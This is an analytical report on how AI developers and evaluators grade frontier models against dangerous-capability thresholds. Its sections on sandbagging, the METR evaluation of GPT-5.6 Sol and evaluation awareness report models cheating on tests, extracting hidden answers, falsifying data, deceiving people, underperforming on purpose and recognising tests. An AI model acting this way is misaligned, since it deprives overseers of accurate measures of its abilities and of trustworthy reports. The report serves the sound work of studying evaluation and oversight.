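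The margin is reliable only if the estimate of the pace is accurate. A developer who tested every six months and relied on AISI's November figure would have chosen a margin of 1.7. At the pace AISI estimated in February, a model just below the alert threshold would have used up that margin in three and a half months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new, faster trend. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also showed that results can improve considerably without the release of a new model, so tests timed to releases may come too late.

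A safety margin relies on a milder ability appearing before the dangerous one, as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, in which case wider margins and more frequent tests would help. Or a third factor, such as a better training method, may produce both abilities at once, in which case there would be no warning to detect and no margin would be wide enough.

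### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has to rely on substitute tests, and laboratory trials with harmless materials give the best evidence among them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers.

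Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a goal for each task but no written protocol, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

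Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Other results were more favourable to AI:

- On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant.
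- The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the chance of any benefit at about 85%. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they decided on it after the trial, but it uses far more of the data.

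Suppose that a threshold required AI to double a novice's chance of success. Both intervals include a factor of 1 (no effect) and a factor of 2, so the trial can neither confirm nor exclude that the threshold was crossed. There were too few successes to tell. Five successes among 76 people could be good luck if the true rate were 3.5%, and four among 77 could be bad luck if the true rate were 7%, which would be a doubling. The pooled estimate is evidence against an effect larger than a factor of 2.62 on a typical task, so it would suggest that a threshold of threefold uplift had not been crossed.

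Hong and colleagues had expected more successes than they saw. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group could detect 90% of the time. Using the internet group's observed success rate, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

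By the usual formulas, a trial with this baseline would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate. It would need about 500 per group to have the same chance of ruling out a doubling if AI made no difference. The current trial involved 153 people for eight weeks, so either version would be a very large undertaking. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people because more of them would succeed, but the tasks would represent the threshold less well.

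The trial is also out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. These models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, an error that later models may make less often. Many participants also did not make full use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

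A finding that AI crosses a threshold stays valid longer than a finding that it does not. If AI had clearly doubled the success rate in 2025, the finding would almost certainly still hold, because newer models are generally at least as capable. Evidence that a model is below a threshold applies only to that model and the way people used it. Even a much larger trial that found no uplift in 2025 would be weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

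Laboratory trials can still correct conclusions drawn from other tests. In Anthropic's trial of written plans, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 2.53. Hong and colleagues saw no comparable increase in practical work, although their participants could use the same model. The two trials measured different things, so neither refutes the other. But a developer who relied only on trials of written plans might well overestimate how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

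### CoBench and saturated tests

Anthropic has similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and its grade rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged this evidence inadequate in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In August, Anthropic kept the risk grade at "low" but was less confident in it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and the commentary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attribute the lower confidence to saturation.

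Models still have room to improve on CoBench, a test in the August report. A model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved in their own work. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

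Model 2 scored 22 points below the mark. Sampling error alone could plausibly explain a gap that large only if CoBench had fewer than about 20 problems. The mark is a bigger source of doubt, because finding the cause of a known problem is only one part of research, alongside choosing what to study and designing experiments. CoBench therefore makes more sense as a test for showing that a threshold has not been crossed. A model that often can't diagnose problems probably can't replace the people who solved them, but a model that scored 90% might still be unable to do the rest of their work.

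The choice of problems also affects the score. Anthropic removed those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which makes the test harder to saturate but changes what a percentage means. Suppose this removed 60% of the original problems, and Model 2 could solve all the removed ones. Its 62.8% on the remaining problems would then be equivalent to about 85% on the original set. A mark of 85% is meaningful only if Anthropic chose it for the filtered set, and Anthropic would need a new mark each time it filtered the set again.

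AISI delays saturation in another way, by limiting each attempt at its main cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and models still seem to be improving at that point. The lower limit makes models easier to compare over time, but scores held down by it cannot show that a model is below a threshold.

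Even with the limit, AISI has few tasks left that are hard enough to test these models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Both models can therefore do these tasks, but the results give no useful upper bound on their abilities.

The grade then depends on the developer's judgement, which may be more or less firm. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It was firmer about automated research, writing that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. How close a model is to doing that is hard to measure, because benchmark scores don't translate directly into the share of the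 work it can do. Model 2 scored about three-quarters of the mark on CoBench, but it could not necessarily do three-quarters of the work.

### Combining weak tests

Several inconclusive tests can together give a fairly clear answer. Suppose a good result on a test is twice as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it. If the odds start even, one good result raises the chance that the model meets the threshold to 67%. Five good results raise it to 97%, provided the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If all five measure the same thing, the chance stays close to 67%.

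Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The index is less likely to mislead than any single benchmark because combining them smooths out their individual quirks. But most of these benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits, so they may miss the same abilities, such as staying hidden from defenders.

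The benefit of adding tests shrinks quickly when the tests share flaws. If the errors of fifteen tests are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error by 74%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 27%, and adding more such tests could never raise it above 29%.

The rule for combining results matters as much as the number of tests. Imagine four independent rule-out tests, each of which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 5% of the time. If one low score is enough to clear a model, the developer will miss a dangerous one about 19% of the time. If all four scores must be low, the developer will very rarely miss a dangerous model but will fail to clear many harmless ones. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error would do. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can get almost any grade from mixed results. Anthropic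 weighed the Opus 4 results informally, which let it take the quality of each test into account but made its reasoning hard for outsiders to check.

A developer learns more from tests with different flaws than from more tests of the same kind. Hong and colleagues suggest that written benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps an untrained novice, while their own trial may understate how much it would help a more skilled user. If both suggestions are right, the real effect for many users is somewhere in between. A developer whose model already scores near the maximum on several written benchmarks would probably learn more from a modest laboratory trial than from another benchmark, even if the trial were inconclusive by itself. However, some flaws can affect very different tests. For example, a model that recognised when it was being tested could deliberately do badly on all of them.

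## What is a low score worth if the model may be underperforming or cheating?

Even apart from sampling error, a low score deserves less trust than a high one, because a model can hide an ability but cannot honestly pass a sound test without having it. When a model scores below its real ability, the cause is often innocent, such as training to refuse dangerous questions. Deliberate underperformance is often called sandbagging. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, a model might sandbag because showing a dangerous ability could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use.

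### How much weight a low score loses

Suppose, using invented figures, that assessors see a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Their test gives a low score to 10% of capable models by accident and to 95% of incapable ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a low-scoring model is capable is:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 4%

In other words, out of 1,000 such models, 30 capable and 665 incapable ones would score low.

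Now suppose that a capable model would underperform on purpose 30% of the time. Of the 300 capable models, 90 would score low on purpose and another 21 by accident. That makes 111 capable models among 776 low scorers, or 14%, which is more than three times the share without deliberate underperformance.

| Chance that a capable model underperforms on purpose | Chance it is capable after a low score | Chance it is capable after a high score |
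|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 87% |
| 30% | 14% | 84% |
| 60% | 22% | 76% |

A high score loses much less of its value. If every capable model hid its ability, a low score would give the assessors essentially no information, and their estimate would return to about 30%.

More testing of the same kind helps only a little, because repetition removes accidental errors but not deliberate underperformance. Even a test with no accidental errors would leave 90 capable models among 790 low scorers, or 11%. Assessors would do better with a technique that restored the full performance of two-thirds of the underperforming models, which would reduce the capable share of low scorers from 14% to 8%.

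The difficulty is that nobody can read the 30% off a set of test results. Successful underperformance looks exactly like a lack of ability.

Cheating instead makes high scores weaker evidence of capability. If undetected cheating raised the share of incapable models that score high from 5% to 25%, the chance that a high scorer is capable would fall from 89% to 61%.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

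When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's cheating made the result almost impossible to interpret. METR wanted to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden material that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

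| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly but found a quicker way. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. When METR excluded these attempts, it had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks.

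The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap is a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure would have thought Sol was unremarkable.

METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. It still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

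That was probably the best available estimate, but the trend only describes what to expect from a typical new model before it is tested. A test is supposed to catch a model that departs from the trend, as Mythos Preview had done in cybersecurity. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

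Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. METR found 19 cheating runs when it measured Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.5, although it used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents at several companies that routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

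Most of the misconduct testers have seen therefore aims at a higher score. On this evidence, the 30% rate of deliberate underperformance in the worked example looks high for current models. But a model that cheats often can still get a misleadingly low score, because the standard method counts each detected attempt to cheat as a failure.

### How often models recognise a test

A model can deliberately underperform much more easily if it can tell a test from real use. Testers usually measure this evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

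OpenAI got a much lower figure from its own simulation of real use. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and let Astra write a new ending. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original conversations, which were not tests, the rate was 0.76%, so models occasionally suspect a test when there is none.

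The difference between 41.1% and 9.6% is probably due largely to the scenarios. Apollo builds situations that tempt a model to deceive, and these may look artificial, while OpenAI started from real work. OpenAI's simulation was still imperfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, the model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

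Several of Anthropic's models show a similar rise. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the rate was higher for that model than for Opus 4.7 and Mythos. One of Anthropic's automated tests suggested the opposite, but the company seemed confident that this result was wrong.

A fall in how often models voice awareness of being tested is not necessarily good news. The system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* says that Opus 4.6 voiced awareness less often than Opus 4.5, but that further analysis suggested it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz expects later models to get better at recognising tests and to mention it less, partly because it will be too obvious to need saying.

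A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. These rates come mostly from tests of how models behave, so they do not measure how often a model recognises a biology quiz, let alone how often it deliberately does badly on one. Apollo's 41.1% therefore cannot replace the 30% in the worked example.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model is aware that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing. Because Astra was so often aware of being tested, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

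OpenAI looked for the same problem in its simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but awareness that the models kept to themselves still might.

When METR tested Sol, it found the model's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches cheating would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra shows fewer faults and more awareness, and OpenAI also finds Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. But better training could produce the same drop in faults, and AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. It is impossible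 to tell which explanation is right from the number of flags alone.

### Checks for underperformance

Refusals are the easiest form of underperformance to correct for, because testers can see them. Astra passed OpenAI's test of hands-on knowledge about biological weapons only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. That method would give Astra about 86% on OpenAI's test, which is still above the mark for High.

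OpenAI also tests "helpful-only" versions, which it trains not to refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, where the Critical mark was 0.60, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about coronaviruses entering cells, where the mark was 0.75, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. So refusals do not explain why Astra fell short of Critical in biology. But a model that doesn't refuse could still hold back, which is much harder for testers to detect.

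In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test how hard it is to detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five versions of an open model. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team, which was not told how each model had been trained, had 160 hours of work to find the underperformers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

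The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three as underperforming. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly below the average expected from tossing a coin.

The training was more useful than it appears from the final tally. Training on a single worked example of the right kind of answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

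That ambiguity matters less for grading. A developer needs to know what a model can do, and can use the score after training without deciding whether the model deliberately underperformed earlier. The higher score is the relevant one if an attacker could steal the model and train it too. That score may overstate the risk if outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service.

There are reasons to doubt that the technique would work as well on a frontier model:

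- The hidden behaviour came from password training, which may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals. On the other hand, models that reason about their strategy may be easier to catch.
- Training the models on other tasks, or training them not to refuse, did not work. Helpful-only versions may therefore miss hidden underperformance.
- All the tests had clear right answers. A developer can write a correct answer to a virology question, but it may have no correct example to offer for a long research project or a new kind of weapon.

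OpenAI has tested the same weakness in Astra by telling it to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge. Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch the model if it underperformed covertly. The experiment gave no sign that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that OpenAI has little reason to infer that Astra is honest just because it hasn't detected deliberate underperformance.

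Outside reviewers have made similar criticisms of Anthropic. Anthropic investigated cheating, sabotage ability and evaluation awareness before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and it graded the risk of sabotage by the model as very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the grade but was unsure about one of the four main claims behind it, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios and wanted Anthropic to study how this affected the results.

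METR also had doubts about how Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. In the final results, none of them thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally given a more worrying answer, including two who said it was already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Rechecking only the high answers tends to bias a survey's results downward, just as underperformance biases a test's results downward.

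### What graders can do about it

A developer can keep the lower grade and admit more doubt. In the worked example, the assessors would report a 14% rather than a 4% chance that the model is dangerous. METR did something similar with Sol when it published three incompatible figures and a separate judgement. But this approach works only if readers can see which part of the doubt comes from possible underperformance, since more trials would not reduce that part.

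Giving a higher grade by default is safer but causes more false alarms. Suppose a developer gave a high grade to any model with more than a 10% chance of being capable. The possibility of underperformance would then change the grade even if the score stayed the same, and 86% of the low-scoring models that received the high grade would not actually be capable. OpenAI is similarly cautious in how it treats refusals in biology, but it graded Astra below High in AI self-improvement even though it describes its test scores as lower bounds on ability.

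Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems, because a model has less incentive to disguise its behavior during ordinary work. METR said it would have been less confident in the grade for Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It drew on the companies' information about how they used these agents and on records of real incidents, and gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

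Developers grade a model at release, before the public has used it, so they look for substitutes for that experience. Anthropic piloted Opus 4.8 among its own staff and tested it in environments that it believed the model could not tell from real use. Mowshowitz was not sure that this counted as mitigating the problem. The method depends on Anthropic being right about what the model can recognise.

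Anthropic sometimes relies on an earlier model's record instead. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its argument partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already graded as very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. But if Fable 5 had hidden something in its tests, the resulting error would carry over to the assessment of Opus 5.

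Real use is also more informative about some dangers than others. Over weeks of ordinary work, a misaligned model has many chances to misbehave, and someone may notice if it does. But ordinary work provides very little evidence about whether a model could help make a biological weapon, because hardly any users try to use it for that and the safeguards should stop those who do.

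## What happens when evaluators disagree about the grade?

Evaluators who have seen the same test results can give a model different grades. They may trust the tests to different degrees, interpret the threshold differently, or have evidence that the others lack. A developer who consults several evaluators must then combine their grades into one or publish the disagreement.

### Any alarm, majority or unanimity

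Suppose three independent evaluators each flag 70% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones (the figures are invented). If one flag is enough for a high grade, a capable model doesn't get one only when all three evaluators fail to flag it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. So 97% of capable models get the high grade, but so do 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of incapable ones. If a high grade requires flags from all three evaluators, only 0.7³ = 34% of capable models get it, along with 0.1% of incapable ones.

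The last two columns of the table count errors among 1,000 models, 300 of them capable.

| Rule for a high grade | Share of capable models that get it | Share of incapable models that get it | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 70% | 10% | 90 | 70 |
| Any alarm | 97% | 27% | 8 | 190 |
| Majority | 78% | 3% | 65 | 20 |
| Unanimity | 34% | 0.1% | 197 | 1 |

The best rule depends on how much harm each error does. Switching from a majority rule to an any-alarm rule prevents 57 misses but causes 170 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. A unanimity rule is better than a majority rule only if a false alarm does more than seven times as much harm as a miss, which seems unlikely for a biological weapons threshold. The best rule also depends on how common capable models are. If only 3% of models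 were capable, a miss would have to do about 42 times as much harm as a false alarm for the any-alarm rule to be better than the majority rule.

A developer can also publish each evaluator's verdict. A reader who initially puts the chance that a model is capable at 30% should lower it to 2% if no evaluator flags the model and 25% if one does, and raise it to 88% if two do and 99% if three do. If the same reader learns only that at least one evaluator flagged the model, they should put the chance at 61%, and they cannot tell the 25% case from the 99% case. But the developer still needs one of the other rules to decide which safeguards to switch on.

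Counting votes makes sense only when the evaluators have evidence of similar quality. If one evaluator has watched a model break into a hardened system and two others have only seen it fail, the model is capable of breaking in, even if the other two vote that it isn't.

### Three evaluators with one set of tests

These figures assume that the evaluators make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that they all look at the same tests, and that all three follow the test result in 80% of cases and judge independently in the other 20%. Each evaluator is still as accurate as before.

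| Rule for a high grade | Independent evaluators: capable / incapable | Shared tests: capable / incapable |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 97% / 27% | 75% / 13% |
| Majority | 78% / 3% | 72% / 9% |
| Unanimity | 34% / 0.1% | 63% / 8% |

When evaluators share tests, the choice of rule for combining their results matters much less, because every rule gives results close to those of one evaluator, who flags 70% of capable models and 10% of the rest. A flag from one evaluator raises the chance that the model is capable from 30% to 75%. Flags from three independent evaluators would raise it to 99%, but flags from three who share tests raise it only to 77%.

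An outside review of a developer's own report can miss the developer's mistakes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could find gaps in the reasoning, but they would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had misread its own data. METR relied less on any one company's reasoning in its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it assessed four companies itself, although much of the information still came from them.

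### Measuring agreement

Evaluators can agree often by luck. Two people who each flag a tenth of all models at random would agree 82% of the time, mostly because neither flags anything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two evaluators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example with independent evaluators, any two agree on 75% of the models. Each flags 28% of models, so they would agree on 60% by chance, and kappa is about 0.38.

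Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among evaluators as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of evaluators and with missing verdicts. It can also count a disagreement between "very low" and "low" as smaller than one between "very low" and "high", which suits graded categories. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it for the analysis of texts, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

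It is unclear whether any developer requires a minimum kappa before publishing a grade. METR used no such statistic in its May 2026 review of Anthropic and described its level of agreement in words. A minimum could even be harmful, because a developer could reach it just by giving every evaluator the same tests. In the example with shared tests, kappa rises from 0.38 to 0.88, although the three verdicts together are worth less.

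Kappa also changes with the mix of models. If only 2% of the models were capable, the same independent evaluators would have a kappa of 0.07, even though they were just as accurate. Nobody can calculate a useful kappa from one model, or from the few that a company releases in a year. Kappa is more useful at a stage with many items to judge, such as when experts score dozens of written plans. If those experts barely agree, their average score deserves little weight in the grade.

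### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic has also used its employees as evaluators because they know what its research involves. For Claude Opus 4.5, it applied a majority rule to the threshold for automated AI research. The model would stay below the threshold if most surveyed employees thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. With 16 respondents, the first condition would still hold if seven said the model could replace a junior researcher.

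Whether a minority that large should worry anyone depends on the mistakes employees make. Suppose four out of 16 employees say that the model can do the job. If they were as reliable as the evaluators in the first example, and as independent, this result would be about 220 times more likely if the model were incapable than if it were capable, and the majority would be right. But employees might often miss a capable model's abilities because they use it only for narrow tasks. If only 40% would recognise a capable model, and 2% would wrongly say yes to an incapable one, the same four votes would be about 440 times more likely with a capable model. A majority rule is safe only if most people who work with a capable model would notice what it can do.

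The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, had a different problem. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it. METR wanted the survey to include an option for a chance below 1%, or to let people give their own percentage.

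METR found several other weaknesses. It thought that the survey's wording, in particular, might have led employees to understate the model's abilities:

- Anthropic named the survey after the threshold and told respondents that it was a main input for ruling that threshold in or out.
- The label above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- Anthropic did not describe well how much access respondents had had to the model, or for how long.
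- Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work, as METR had learned from its own trials with software developers. It was especially sceptical of their guesses about what better tools could get out of a model they had hardly used.

Eleven respondents initially chose "unlikely", which would have been enough to settle this question under the majority rule for Opus 4.5. Anthropic instead contacted the other five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

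However, one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that one participant did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

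The miscount matters more for trust than for the arithmetic. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes is 17%, compared with 18% for 15 employees. The follow-up had a much larger effect, reducing the share of worrying answers from 31% to zero. METR rated it a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

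Anthropic's threshold for automated research is twice the usual pace of progress, and by the autumn its employees' own estimates were far above that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR drew on interviews and informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, because someone can do a task 12 times faster while the project waits for computing power or a decision. But the gap shows how much the grade could depend on whether Anthropic asks its staff or measures its progress.

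### METR agrees with the grade and disputes the case for it

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments at least five times since October 2025. Each time it agreed with the overall risk grade but had doubts about part of the argument or evidence.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) graded the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work as very low but not completely negligible. METR and an internal team at Anthropic reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence. Both endorsed the grade but questioned some of the reasoning. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers but did not accept every concern, and thought that more time would have resolved some of the disputes. They published the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus, so readers could see the disagreements.

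In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It rated the reasoning and the information behind Anthropic's main claims separately from its own agreement with each claim. These are the ratings in its updated review:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
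| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |

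METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could make research progress dangerously fast without automating all of it, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

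METR could agree with the "very low" grade because it had evidence beyond Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. With only Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so an outside evaluator with a vote in February might well have opposed the grade.

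Anthropic planned corrections in response. METR then wrote a second version of its review, which assumed that Anthropic would explain the missing answer and describe the tool improvements as "modest". The second version therefore drops both complaints and lists no problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR advised readers to use the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. METR (2026) had issued two versions of its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report for the same reason. Corrections made during a review improve the report, but readers need the earlier version to know how reliable the first assessment was.

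The next two reviews covered the August report. By then, Anthropic had raised its risk grade for misaligned models to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues published a relatively lightweight review of the section on misaligned models on 20 October. After Anthropic read it, the reviewers adjusted some wording and part of their method but changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz's summary was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

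### Had Anthropic's models crossed the early warning threshold?

The other review, which METR published on 5 November, contains the clearest disagreement so far. Anthropic sets its early warning threshold at the point where automation doubles the pace of progress. It had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

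Both positions can be right, because the threshold, a doubling, is far below the danger it is meant to flag. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is most worried about AI research that speeds itself up until a single year brings progress equivalent to a thousandfold increase in scale, or far more.

METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

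The estimate alone cannot settle the dispute. At 1.9 times the old pace, progress is just short of double even if AI caused all of the acceleration. At 2.8 times, AI would have to account for at least 56% of the increase, and METR's finding that it accounts for "most" would probably meet that threshold. If AI was already speeding up research by 10% before October 2025, the lower estimate would mean that progress is now about 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. The date also matters, because METR's study ran into October and covered two models that Anthropic finished after July.

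Evaluators may also disagree because they count different models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outside evaluator without access to the internal models could have disagreed with METR in good faith.

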